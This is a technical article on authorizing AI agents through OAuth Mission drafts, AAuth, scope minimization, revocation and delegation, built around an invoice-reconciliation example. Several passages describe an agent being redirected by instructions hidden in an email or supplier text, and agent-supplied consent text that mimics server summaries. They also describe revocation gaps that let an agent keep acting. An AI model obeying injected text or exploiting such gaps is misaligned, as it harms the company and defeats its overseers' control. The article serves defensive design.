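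MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let *x(s)* be 1 if the program selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't:

*Minimise the sum of cost(s) · x(s) over all scopes, so that every planned call has at least one selected scope that permits it.*

Each scope's score is the number of methods it permits, and lower is better. Suppose the invoice agent plans to list invoices, open one and post an entry. One scope permits four methods, including listing and opening invoices. Another permits three, including posting an entry. A full-access scope permits twenty, including all three the agent needs. The two narrow scopes have a combined score of 7, compared with 20 for the full-access scope, so they are the better choice.

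Zhu and colleagues compared this program with language models that received the same plan and the full list of scopes. They used invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. Three proprietary models, among them GPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the optimal set of scopes in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. Newer models would probably do better, but the program solves the problem exactly, gives the same answer every time, and adds only 1–6% to the running time.

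The researchers also checked the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to users' accounts, and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission to use 50 methods but needed only 32. It could have modified and deleted emails, although the only function it offered users was reading them.

"Smallest" depends on how the program measures size. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope relies on its cost model to choose among the remaining options and doesn't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Two scopes might each permit five methods, but one exposes bank details and the other delivery dates. Counting methods would rank them equally, though the manager could easily choose between them. Zhu and colleagues do let developers substitute a different measure.

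The larger problem is that the agent writes the plan. MiniScope can establish which permissions a plan needs, but only the user can judge whether the plan suits the task. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to answer an email that contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope correctly computes that the new plan needs full access to Gmail. The user then sees a request for full access and can refuse it. But if she granted full access last week and told the system to remember her choice, she doesn't see a request.

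### What the manager approves and what the hashes fix

McGuinness requires the consent page to show the derived permissions, with the goal and the limits as context. A page that shows only the goal doesn't conform to the draft, because nothing guarantees that the permissions match the goal. For example, the permission for journal entries has no date limit, but the goal mentions the third quarter, so a manager who read only the goal would assume that every permission was limited to that quarter.

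The page must also separate the server's findings from text the agent supplied. Otherwise an agent could end its stated goal with "Access: read only", and the manager might mistake this for the server's summary. If the agent proposed permissions, the page must show what the server changed in them. If the permissions change while she is reading, the server must ask for her consent again.

When she accepts, the server records the Mission and computes two hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. One hash, `intent_hash`, covers the approved description of the task, and the other, `authority_hash`, covers the approved permissions. The server computes each in the same way:

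1. It puts the description or the permissions into a wrapper together with the server's own address and a label for the kind of content.
2. It writes the result in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spaces between them, so that any program produces exactly the same bytes.
3. It applies SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

The label prevents anyone from passing off a hash of the task as a hash of the permissions, and the address prevents them from moving an approval to another server. If someone later changes "500.00" to "5000.00" in the record, the permissions no longer match their hash. Changing it to "500" also breaks the match, although the server treats the two amounts as equal when it compares limits.

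With separate hashes for the permissions and the manager's description of the task, a service that holds the full list of permissions can verify it without seeing the description. An auditor can verify both. The hash of the permissions doesn't identify the job, since next quarter's reconciliation could have its own approval with identical permissions.

Neither hash proves that the manager understood the permissions or that the page displayed them accurately. A faulty page could show $500 while the server recorded $5,000, and both hashes would still be valid. An optional companion to the draft adds a third hash, over the text that the server prepared for display, but this still doesn't establish what appeared on her screen. Purchase approvals try to reduce this problem with a trusted screen. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026)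 proposes putting cryptographic proof of the user's confirmation into the token itself, which would help in a dispute over whether she had confirmed anything.

### What people grant when an agent asks

All of this relies on the approver to notice an excessive permission. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this. The researchers recruited 205 adults in the US, removed two for invalid responses, and asked the rest to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools, in areas such as travel, health and finance. The options were to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question came with a warning that it might include such data.

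Nearly all participants (95.1%) chose at least once to always share data. Only 3.0% never shared unneeded data, and 90% shared it in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and still shared it in more than a third of cases when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

The data were imaginary, so participants had less reason for care than they would with their own bank details. But the researchers had just asked them about their privacy concerns to make them cautious, and a busy manager gets no such preparation. Participants were more careful with money, choosing to always share data in 22.2% of finance decisions, compared with 55.6% of entertainment decisions. Approving an agent's access to ledgers is a different task from sharing personal data, but people seem unlikely to find it easier.

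Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these decisions, so that software could make some of them for the user. It combines a language model, which is given the person's earlier choices, with a method that finds other people who chose similarly. On 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, it was right 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only 25.9% of requests.

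These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The test covered only "always" and "never" decisions, leaving out the presumably harder cases in which people wanted the system to ask again. Participants also granted 69% of the requests in the test, so a program that granted everything would be right 69% of the time. With no record of a person's earlier choices, the model was right 66.9% of the time, though it refused most of the requests that people wanted refused. Giving it a person's answers to one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points.

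A more basic objection is that the model predicts what people would choose, and people often choose to share too much. Even a perfectly accurate model would reproduce that habit. It might save the manager time, but she couldn't use it to find out whether the agent had asked for something the task didn't need.

### Asking too often or too rarely

If the agent asks before every step, the manager will start approving by reflex, but if it asks only once, at the start, she has to approve enough access for everything that might come up. Products differ in how often they ask. According to Zhu and colleagues, Claude asked about every call to a custom tool server, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asked only about high-risk actions such as network access, and the connectors in both companies' assistants asked once, when the user set them up.

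MiniScope groups similar tool calls under one permission to reduce how often the user must confirm. The user can grant each permission for a single use, for the current session, or permanently. MiniScope simulated three months of Gmail use with several kinds of user, from one who grants every permission permanently to one who grants every permission for a single use. Depending on the user, between 18% and 60% of requests needed a confirmation. One simulated user, a language model told to be security-conscious, faced about a quarter as many confirmations as it would have if every method needed its own permission.

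A simulated user doesn't get tired, so this experiment measures how often the system interrupts, not whether a person would decide better. Part of the reduction in interruptions comes from permanent grants, the broad kind that the approach was meant to avoid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging such systems by the attacks they prevent, their burden on users, and the legitimate actions they wrongly refuse. A system that asked about everything would look good if judged only by the attacks it prevented.

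Other remedies are meant to reserve the manager's attention for decisions that need it. Janus, as Zhou and Zhang describe it, applies standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. Prudentia intervenes earlier and steers the agent towards plans that don't need special approval. McGuinness deliberately adds friction by requiring a company to set a minimum login strength for approving high-risk authority, such as irreversible actions or commitments to outsiders. The agent's description can raise that minimum but not lower it.

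Under the invoice mandate, the manager approves the agent's permissions once for the quarter, and the agent then asks her only about discrepancies of $500 or more. If 12 of the 300 invoices have one, she makes 13 decisions instead of several hundred. The 12 invoice decisions are also easier to make well than the initial approval, because she knows the suppliers and can look up the order behind an invoice, whereas she may have only a rough idea of what `journal-entries.write` allows.

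## Tying tokens to the mandate and ending both together

The manager approves the invoice mandate once, on Monday, but the agent may work until Friday and need a couple of hundred access tokens, each lasting ten minutes. In McGuinness's draft, the authorization server keeps the approved Mission, refers to it in every token, and checks that it is still active whenever the agent requests another.

### How one approval governs many tokens

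A token issued under the Mission contains the detailed permissions, such as posting entries of at most $500. It also has a field like this one, shown with an invented identifier and a shortened hash:

```json
"mission": {
  "id": "msn_7Yt4KqPz2LwX",
  "issuer": "https://login.accounting.example",
  "authority_hash": "sha-256:l3KvZ4mP5x0w..."
}
```

The three entries identify the Mission, the server that holds it and the permissions the manager accepted. The field grants no access, because the accounting service checks each request against the permissions elsewhere in the token. But if the service logs the Mission's identifier with each request, an auditor can find everything the agent did there for this job.

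When a token is about to expire, renewal works as follows:

1. The agent sends the authorization server its refresh token.
2. The server looks up the Mission behind it.
3. If the Mission is active, the server issues a new token, which can't be broader than the approved permissions or last longer than the Mission.
4. If the Mission has ended, the server refuses, and the agent can't get another token for the job.

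The server makes the same check when it issues the first token and when the agent exchanges one token for another. The check and the issuing have to be one indivisible step. Otherwise the manager could revoke the Mission just after the check, and the server would still issue the token.

The example mandate also let the server issue tokens only 200 times. Each renewal counts once, even if it returns both an access token and a new refresh token, and refused requests don't count. With ten-minute tokens, the limit allows 33 hours and 20 minutes of continuous work, so an agent that started at 9:00 on Monday would run out at 18:20 on Tuesday. With one-minute tokens, it would run out at 12:20 on Monday. A company that shortens its tokens' lifetime therefore has to raise this limit too.

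None of this helps if the agent can get an ordinary token for the same service. That token might carry the same permissions, but revoking the Mission wouldn't stop the agent from renewing it. McGuinness lets a service reject any token without the mission field, and tells companies to issue ordinary tokens for such a service only under a documented policy.

### The states of a mandate

The core draft has three states, and an optional companion draft adds a way to pause a Mission or mark it as complete:

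| State | How the Mission gets there | Can the server issue tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The approver accepts it | Yes |
| Revoked | The principal's user, the approver or a policy ends it early | No, permanently |
| Expired | Its end date passes | No, permanently |
| Suspended (optional) | Someone pauses it | No, unless someone resumes it |
| Completed (optional) | Someone reports that the work is finished | No, permanently |

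Companies may add their own states, and a service that receives a state it doesn't recognize must treat the Mission as inactive. For example, a service built before anyone had defined "suspended" would refuse the agent, since wrongly refusing an agent is safer than wrongly letting it act.

Both the manager and an administrator must be able to revoke the Mission without having any of its tokens, since the agent holds those. Withdrawing a single token, perhaps because it leaked, shouldn't end the whole Mission unless the company has documented that it does.

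The reason for stopping affects what should happen to unfinished work. *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, an essay on McGuinness's blog, suggests that when a task is complete, the remaining tokens can be left to expire. During a suspension, work should wait in a queue. After a cancellation, systems should reverse unfinished work where they can, and after a policy violation they should reject even tokens that haven't expired. Suppose the invoice agent has posted half of a correction that moves $300 between two accounts. If the manager has only paused the job, the agent should leave the entry alone, but if she has cancelled it, somebody should reverse the entry. The core draft's "revoked" state doesn't distinguish these cases.

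### Eight minutes after a revocation

Suppose the manager learns on Tuesday afternoon that the company's outside accountants are already correcting the same invoices. She revokes the Mission so that the agent doesn't correct them too.

| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | The agent renews its token | The Mission is active, so the new token is valid until 14:08 |
| 14:00 | The manager revokes the Mission | The authorization server will issue no more tokens |
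| 14:01 | The agent posts a $300 adjustment | The accounting service accepts it |
| 14:06 | The agent asks for a fresh token | The authorization server refuses |
| 14:07 | The agent uploads a file of 60 adjustments | The accounting service accepts the file and puts it in a queue |
| 14:08 | The token expires | The service refuses new requests but may still be working through the file |

The accounting service works as designed at 14:01. It checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions, which are all in order, and in the draft's basic design it never contacts the authorization server. The token still limits the agent to adjustments of at most $500. But at one adjustment every five seconds, the agent could post 96 in eight minutes, worth up to $48,000 in total. Revocation doesn't reverse any of them, so the company would have to find them in the log and correct them.

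Eight minutes is worse than average. If the agent always holds a ten-minute token and the manager revokes the mandate at a random moment, the token has five minutes left on average and ten at most.

The company has three ways to reduce the delay:

| Method | When the service stops accepting new requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute tokens | By 14:01 | 480 renewals in an eight-hour day instead of 48, and the agent stops within a minute if the authorization server fails |
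| A live status check for every request | At the first request after 14:00 | An extra call each time, and a decision about what to do when the authorization server doesn't answer |
| A pushed notice to the service | Usually within seconds of 14:00 | Both sides must build the connection, and a lost notice means waiting until 14:08 |

For a live check, the accounting service uses OAuth's token introspection standard to check with the authorization server whether the token is still valid. McGuinness extends the server's reply to cover the Mission as well as the token, so after 14:00 the reply is "active: false" with the Mission's state given as "revoked". This lets the service distinguish a cancelled job from a faulty token. The introspection standard advises against giving details about inactive tokens, so the server may reveal the state only to a service that is entitled to it.

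If the authorization server doesn't respond, the accounting service can refuse the request, which stops legitimate work, or accept it, which brings back the original delay. A sensible compromise for the invoice task would be to check with the server before each posting but let the agent read invoices on the token alone. Eight extra minutes of read access does little harm here, though it would matter more with the unpublished figures in the board presentation example.

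Pushed notices avoid a check on every request. The core draft doesn't define them, but another optional companion does, using an existing standard for sending security events between services. The accounting service would have to keep a record of each revoked Mission until the last token issued under it had expired.

All three methods apply only to new requests, so they can't recall the file that the service accepted at 14:07. *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* describes the same problem with a bulk data export. The user ends the mission and the server sends the export service a revocation, but the agent's request is already in the queue, so the export goes ahead. A service can prevent this only by checking again before it carries out queued work. Before letting an agent upload files of adjustments, the company should therefore find out whether the accounting service makes this second check.

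### Somebody has to report that the purpose has ended

At 14:00 the manager knew the job should stop and had a way to stop it. Often nobody has both the knowledge and the means. Live status checks wouldn't have helped in the board presentation example, because nobody notified the authorization server of the vote, and it would have kept reporting the mandate as active.

Some tasks end with an event that software records, such as the closing of a support ticket. The *AAuth-Mission* draft gives only an illustration of how an implementation might use such an event. When a ticket closes, the ticketing system sends the server a message with the event type ("ticket_closed"), the ticket's number, and a request to complete the mission. The server then checks that the message comes from the ticketing system and fits the mission's current state. Someone has to build this connection and link each mission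 to its ticket.

For the invoice task, the accounting service could send a message when the manager closes the third quarter in the books. A forged message would interrupt the work but give nobody new access, so the server can reasonably require less proof for it than for a request to resume. However, if a colleague closes the quarter too early and the mission ends as completed, nobody can reactivate it, and the manager has to approve a new one.

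*AAuth-Mission* would also let the agent report that it has finished. Reporting takes little effort, needs no connection to other systems, and can only reduce the agent's access. It is least dependable when access most needs to end, because an agent misdirected by hidden text from a supplier may not report anything. A meeting or a change of plan leaves no record in any system unless a person enters one.

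The end date therefore has to cover cases that no event signals and no person reports. If the agent needs more time, the manager has to approve a new Mission, which also makes her consider whether she still wants the work done.

### AAuth's missions and mission command

AAuth, the protocol that doesn't extend OAuth, takes its idea of a mission from the military doctrine of mission command, or *Auftragstaktik*. Under this doctrine, commanders give a unit an objective, their intent and the constraints, then let it act without asking permission at every step. The German name includes *Auftrag*, the legal term for a representative's duties.

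An AAuth mission is a text. In the example in *AAuth-Mission*, an agent proposes to research the prices of "our top 3 competitors" and write a report. The server that approves missions adds the competitors' names, the location of the company's own prices and the folder for the report. A hash of the approved text identifies the mission. The server may ask questions before it approves. This suits AAuth, which already lets a server reply that a request is pending while the agent waits. *Mission Architecture on AAuth* lists this as one of at least five ways AAuth looks cleaner than an extension of OAuth, which wasn't designed for such conversations.

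Under AAuth, the agent doesn't have to know in advance which services it will need. Each time it requests a token, the server compares the request with the mission text, using fixed rules, a language model or a person. Under McGuinness's rules, the manager has to approve a new Mission before the invoice agent can use the warehouse's delivery records. An AAuth server could treat checking deliveries as part of reconciling invoices and issue the token without asking her.

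That would probably be the right decision, but a different server might read the same text and refuse. *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer* observes that AAuth lets an auditor establish that a request belonged to a mission, but not that it was within the mission's limits, because each system interprets the text for itself. Sentences also can't be compared as reliably as $500 and $400, so nobody can prove that a token is narrower than the mission behind it. The essay accepts this as a practical choice, since the industry doesn't yet have enough experience to agree on a universal language for authority. Its author created the rival design, and so has an interest in the comparison.

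Mission command also depends on officers who share years of training with their commander and are accountable for what they do. An AI agent has no comparable accountability, so the server's decisions have to control the agent more tightly than a commander's decisions would control an officer.

*AAuth-Mission* describes six states, the five in the table above plus "proposed". Version 01 of the main AAuth protocol has only "active" and "terminated". Its stated reason for leaving out suspension is that the server can't contact an agent, so the agent learns that a mission has changed only when it checks with the server. A suspended agent would have to keep checking, with no way to tell when to stop. The protocol recommends ending the mission instead and creating a new one for the changed circumstances.

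The essay illustrates the drawback with a compliance officer who wants to pause an agent three days into a financial task while she investigates. She can only terminate the mission, and the agent then has to guess whether to hold its unfinished work or abandon it. The delay after a revocation also remains. The AAuth server can send a service a request to reject a token early, but only if the service has built an endpoint for this; otherwise the token works until it expires.

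### What existing standards do without a mission

In the agent-authentication draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, the agent is an OAuth client with its own identity, the token names the manager as the user, and the agent obtains tokens for whatever services its task requires. McGuinness's draft adopts this identity model and adds a step for deriving the agent's permissions from its mission, which the first draft leaves open.

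Under the Kasselman draft alone, the token from 13:58 would still expire at 14:08, but the authorization server would have no Mission to check at 14:06, so it would renew the token unless someone had revoked the agent's refresh token. This matters little with one service and one refresh token. If the agent used six services with a separate refresh token for each, the manager would have to find and revoke all six, and she might not know they existed.

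### Objections to a separate mandate object

*Mission Bound OAuth Profile* says the most natural objection, which engineers who already use OAuth may raise, is that Rich Authorization Requests are enough. These requests leave out the task, and they have no state of their own that could be marked as revoked. Grant Management, an existing design from the financial sector, is harder to dismiss because it gives each consent a lasting record that the user can look up and revoke. McGuinness replies that such a record contains no task, no hash of what the user approved, and no rule that ties the issuing of tokens to it. This reply isn't very strong for a company with a single authorization server, because revoking the consent and its refresh tokens would stop most of what the manager wants stopped. She would lose the recorded purpose, which helps an auditor but doesn't stop the agent.

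The proposal is also complicated. Besides the core draft, McGuinness lists five optional companions, covering use across organisations, evidence of consent, widening a Mission, Mission status, and pushed notices. *Mission-Bound OAuth*, the essay series that accompanies the proposal, ends with an argument against it. An authorization server that used to issue credentials would also have to govern tasks, control their life cycle and keep the record of every Mission. A fault in the server could then stop every agent in the company, and an attacker who broke in could take control of all their tasks.

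The alternative in that essay is to keep missions and their state in a separate service, with OAuth as one way to act on them. *Why a Mission Authority Server* develops this design, in which both OAuth and AAuth servers consult the separate server before they issue tokens. Each mission stays on one server for its whole life, and the design doesn't cover sharing a mission between servers. A company that uses both protocols could revoke a mission once for both. But it would have another critical server to protect, so the design mostly moves the concentrated risk rather than reducing it. For a company that uses only OAuth, keeping the mission in the authorization server seems simpler.

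The shared Mission identifier also reduces privacy. Every token carries it, so any two services can compare records and learn that they are serving the same task. This helps with auditing invoices, but it also means that a clinic and a pharmacy can link a person's appointment to their order if an agent arranged both as part of one task. McGuinness chose a shared identifier because auditors need a stable one, and leaves separate identifiers for each service to future work. The permissions in a token can also reveal business information, such as the largest adjustment an agent may post, so he recommends a separate token for each service, containing only the permissions relevant to it.

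According to the draft, a Mission would add overhead without benefit for many uses. It is intended for approved tasks that involve more than one token, request or service, not for single requests, routine connections between programs, or short authorizations that last exactly as long as the task. If the manager asks an agent to look up one invoice, an ordinary five-minute token is enough. Even for longer tasks, the draft describes its own controls as sufficient only for low-risk work. An agent that takes consequential actions also needs software that checks each action.

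### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. A working group may adopt a draft and develop it further, which is a sign of support but doesn't make it a standard.

| Status | Documents |
|---|---|
| Published standards | OAuth 2.0, Token Exchange, Rich Authorization Requests, token introspection |
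| Adopted by the OAuth working group | OAuth 2.1, Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, Token Status List, Transaction Tokens |
| Individual drafts | McGuinness's Mission draft and its companions, the Kasselman draft, the main AAuth protocol |
| Past its expiry date | *AAuth-Mission* |

McGuinness's July version is due to expire on 7 January 2027. *AAuth-Mission*, which reported no known implementations, had an expiry date of 4 October 2026.

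The adopted drafts provide useful parts of the system. The Identity Assertion grant lets an employee's login at her company's identity provider serve as the basis for access to another firm's application. McGuinness co-wrote it, and *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*, which lists the group's work, includes a May 2026 version. Token Status List lets a service download the status of many tokens at once, which would be a compromise between checking every request and waiting for tokens to expire. It was in the IETF's final review in January, when Looker (2026) replied on the group's mailing list to a reviewer's formal objection. Transaction Tokens carry the context of a request through a chain of internal services. McGuinness lists adding a reference to the Mission as possible future work.

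NIST has started with requirements, publishing ten principles on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

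A company can meet some of these principles without a mandate, since tightly scoped tokens are already possible, as NIST said in August. Revoking access is harder if nobody can find all of an agent's tokens, and a Mission would help most with this problem. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans to test example systems built from commercially available technology and publish a practice guide, so the guide is unlikely to rely on a draft that few or no products support.

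The agency's request for comments in February drew about 650 emailed responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote the principles, told a conference that respondents disagreed about whether agents need gradual changes to existing standards or something new. The larger group preferred gradual change, which favours the Kasselman draft and OAuth extensions over AAuth.

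## Passing part of the authority to another agent

Many of the company's 300 invoices are poor scans, so the invoice agent hands the reading to a second agent that specialises in documents. The second agent has to open invoices and return the amounts and dates, but it doesn't need to post anything.

If the invoice agent passes on its own token, the reader can post entries of up to $500 as well as read. If it is a bearer token, the accounting service can't detect that a different agent is using it. If the token works only with the invoice agent's secret key, the reader needs that key too, which exposes every other token tied to it.

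In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues compare this to telling a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub. You can't cancel the friend's access without cancelling your own, and the club can't tell which of you came in. They count sharing as delegation only if the giver can revoke the recipient's access separately and the owner can tell when the recipient has used it.

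The reader is also the agent most exposed to suppliers' text. If it can only read, a hidden instruction to credit $480 can't make it post the credit itself. This is a good reason for attenuation, which means passing on authority that can be narrower than the original but never broader.

### The subset rule

In McGuinness's draft, the rule that keeps the Mission within the agent's proposal also keeps a helper's permissions within the Mission. Let *p* be a permission in the Mission and *c* the permission proposed for the reader. Each has a set of resources *R*, a set of actions *A* and some constraints. Then *c* is a subset of *p* if all of these hold:

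- *R(c) ⊆ R(p)*: the child covers no resource outside the parent's.
- *A(c) ⊆ A(p)*: the child allows no action that the parent doesn't.
- For every constraint *k* in *p*, *k* is also in *c*, and its value in *c* is equal or tighter.

The child may also add constraints. The invoice agent might propose either of these grants, where "branch" stands for the draft's tenant constraint:

| | Mission's read permission | First proposal | Second proposal |
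|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Accounting service | Accounting service | Accounting service |
| Action | `invoices.read` | `invoices.read` | `invoices.read` |
| Issued from | 1 July 2026 | 1 August 2026 | No limit |
| Issued to | 30 September 2026 | 31 August 2026 | No limit |
| Branch | No limit | No limit | Leeds only |
| Result | | Valid | Refused |

The second proposal is limited to one branch, so it might well cover fewer invoices than the Mission does. But it would let the reader open a Leeds invoice from June, something the manager never approved. The server treats a missing constraint as the broadest possible value, so it refuses the proposal without counting invoices.

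Each standard constraint has its own rule for deciding whether a new value is tighter. A later start date is tighter, and so is a smaller amount in the same currency. The draft defines no currency conversion, so the server can't compare 100 euros with 500 dollars and rejects that change. If the server has no way to compare a type of permission, it must not let the agent pass that permission on.

Each child permission must also fit inside a single parent permission. The invoice agent therefore can't combine reading and posting into one entry, even if that entry keeps all the constraints of both, because neither of the Mission's entries contains both actions.

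### Why reading can go two steps and posting none

The subset rule limits how much of a permission an agent can pass on, but the Mission must also allow the agent to pass it on at all. In McGuinness's invoice example, the agent may pass on its permission to read to AI agents, up to a maximum depth of two, but may not pass on its permission to post.

An agent's depth is the number of handovers between it and the approved agent. The invoice agent is at depth 0 and the reader at depth 1. If the reader passes a German invoice to a translation agent, that agent is at depth 2 and may open the invoice. The translator can't get read access for a fourth agent, which would be at depth 3. The server itself must check that a recipient is an AI agent, since otherwise any program could claim to be one.

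The difference between the two permissions suits this job. Reading is easy to divide, and the invoice agent can check the amounts that come back. Posting changes the company's books, and the manager approved one particular agent to do it.

The depth limit doesn't restrict how many readers the invoice agent can use. It would allow fifty readers at depth 1, although with ten-minute tokens they would reach the example Mission's limit of 200 issued tokens in about half an hour.

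Bucci and colleagues think bans on further delegation make systems less secure. An agent that can't delegate may share its secret key or make requests on the other agent's behalf, and either way no one can tell from the log who was responsible. They would let people state a preference against delegation but not enforce it. This is a strong objection to banning delegation of harmless permissions. It is weaker for permission to post entries, because the company wants every entry to go through the invoice agent. Requiring this does little good, however, if the invoice agent posts whatever a helper sends it without checking.

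### Asking the server for a narrower token

Token Exchange, the standard by Jones and colleagues that can put two parties in one token, also works for a chain of agents. In McGuinness's version, the handover has these steps:

1. The authorization server receives the invoice agent's token, with proof of the reader's identity and of the reader's own secret key.
2. It checks that the Mission is still active.
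3. It goes through the permissions and keeps those that the reader may receive at depth 1. The read permission stays and the permission to post drops out. If nothing were left, the server would refuse the request.
4. It issues a token that works only with the reader's key and refers to the same Mission.

If the reader then brings in the translator, the translator's token identifies everyone involved:

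```json
{
  "sub": "finance-manager-417",
  "client_id": "invoice-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translator",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-reader" }
  }
}
```

The manager is still the user, and the invoice agent is still the client. The outermost "act" field identifies the agent now acting, with earlier agents nested inside it. McGuinness considered making each new agent the client, but then the token alone would not show which agent the manager had approved. But because the invoice agent remains the client, a service that logs only the client will record the translator's requests under the invoice agent's name.

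The chain's reliability also depends on the server's record of it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, disclosing or validating the path over several exchanges. The draft proposes six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the path each party sees.

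### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Token Exchange needs the authorization server at every handover. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. An earlier version of the paper, from March, says that asking the server each time is impractical for agents that call tools in rapid succession, work across organisations or have unreliable connections. The last two reasons are better than the first, which seems weak for an agent that spends several seconds on each step, since a call to a server usually takes a fraction of a second.

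The idea is older than AI agents. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a credential to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats. It uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce the right code, and the code doesn't reveal the key. For the invoice task, it would work like this:

1. The accounting service has a secret key *K*. It picks a random identifier *N*, computes *s₀ = HMAC(K, N)*, and gives *N* and *s₀* to the invoice agent.
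2. The invoice agent adds the caveat "read only". It computes *s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")* and gives the reader *N*, the caveat and *s₁*, but not *s₀*.
3. The reader adds "issued in August" for the translator, and computes *s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "issued in August")* in the same way.
4. The translator sends the service *N*, both caveats and *s₂*. The service starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with *s₂*. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

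The translator can't remove "issued in August", because it would need *s₁*, which it never received and can't work out from *s₂*. Adding a caveat can only narrow what the macaroon permits, since every caveat must hold.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party. The company could require proof from its own server that the manager hasn't cancelled the job. This would make the macaroon revocable, but using it would require contacting that server.

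Only a service with the secret key can verify a macaroon. If the warehouse had to check the same macaroon as the accounting service, it would need *K* and could then create macaroons with any permissions. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another Internet-Draft on offline narrowing, gives this as a reason to use a different kind of signature.

Niyikiza's tokens use public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the matching private key can make:

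1. The authorization server signs a root token. It contains the invoice agent's public key, the tools the agent may call, limits on each tool's arguments, a maximum depth and an expiry time.
2. The invoice agent writes a narrower token for the reader's public key, adds a hash of the root token, and signs the result with its own private key.
3. The reader sends both tokens to the enforcement point, with a fresh signature over the tool and the arguments it wants to use.
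4. The enforcement point checks the signatures and hashes, and confirms that the second token is no broader than the first and doesn't outlast it. It needs only the server's public key for this.

The main requirement is that a child token permits only calls that its parent also permits. The rule for arguments is stricter than McGuinness's rule for constraints. Once a token limits any of a tool's arguments, calls to that tool must include every argument the token lists and no others, so a child token has to list exactly the same arguments. If the root token lists only the invoice's date, the invoice agent can't later add a limit on the supplier. The server therefore has to predict which arguments someone may want to restrict and list them in the root token, with any value allowed.

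The hash ties the child token to one parent. Suppose the invoice agent has separate tokens for the third-quarter reconciliation and an audit, and both permit reading August invoices. The reader can't take permission from the reconciliation and present it as part of the audit, even though the permissions match. This matters for mandates because each job has its own approval and end date.

Neil Madden objected on the OAuth mailing list that the parent token remains valid, whereas a macaroon's holder passes on a version from which nobody can recover the earlier code. Niyikiza (2026) replied that an orchestrating agent needs to keep its own authority while it gives narrower tokens to several helpers. A helper that obtains a copy of the parent token still can't use it without the parent's private key. He conceded that his design lacks this property of macaroons, so anyone who steals the invoice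 agent's key gets everything its token permits.

### Traceability, revocation and reliance on a server

| | Token Exchange under a Mission | Macaroons | Niyikiza's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over authority | The server must be available | No contact needed | No contact needed |
| Who can verify the token | Any service that trusts the server's public key | Only a holder of the secret key | Anyone who trusts the server's public key |
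| Record of the handover | The agents, as the server recorded them | The caveats, but not who added them | The key that signed each step |
| Stopping a helper early | The server refuses to issue more tokens | Requires a caveat for this purpose | Left out of the draft |

Suppose the invoice agent receives a one-hour root token at 13:50 and the manager cancels the job at 14:00. With Niyikiza's tokens, the reader can continue until 14:50, and the invoice agent can still add another helper at 14:20. The server doesn't track the tokens that agents derive, so it may have no record of the reader. Niyikiza accepts this limitation so that tokens can be verified without a server, and recommends short lifetimes.

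For the invoice task, Token Exchange seems the better choice because the company has one authorization server and wants to be able to stop the work. The company could also combine the two approaches by having the server issue ten-minute root tokens while the Mission is active and letting the agents narrow them offline. Every helper's access would then end within ten minutes of a revocation.

This would mean building on unfinished work. Niyikiza's proposal is an individual draft that expires on 17 December 2026. It has a reference implementation, but the formal verification of its narrowing rules is in progress.

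### Revoking access that has more than one source

A company would probably use the same reader for several jobs. Suppose an expense-audit agent has also given the reader access to the August invoices, and the company then withdraws the invoice agent's grant. If the software responds by cutting off the reader and everything below it, the audit stops too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent keep its access while at least one valid path of delegations connects it to a trusted starting point. Let *G* be the network of delegations, *e* the delegation that somebody withdraws, and *reach(G)* the set of agents with at least one valid path. The agents that should lose access are:

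*reach(G) \ reach(G without e)*

The backslash means "except for", so these are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal but have none after it. In the example, the reader and the translator below it keep their access through the audit agent.

When the company withdraws several delegations at once, software has to remove all of them before it looks for remaining paths. Suppose the company withdraws both the invoice agent's grant and the audit agent's. If software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the reader still has authority through the other agent, so it doesn't remove the reader, even though no valid path is left. Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on sets of withdrawals in random networks, and it missed at least one agent in 21% of cases on average.

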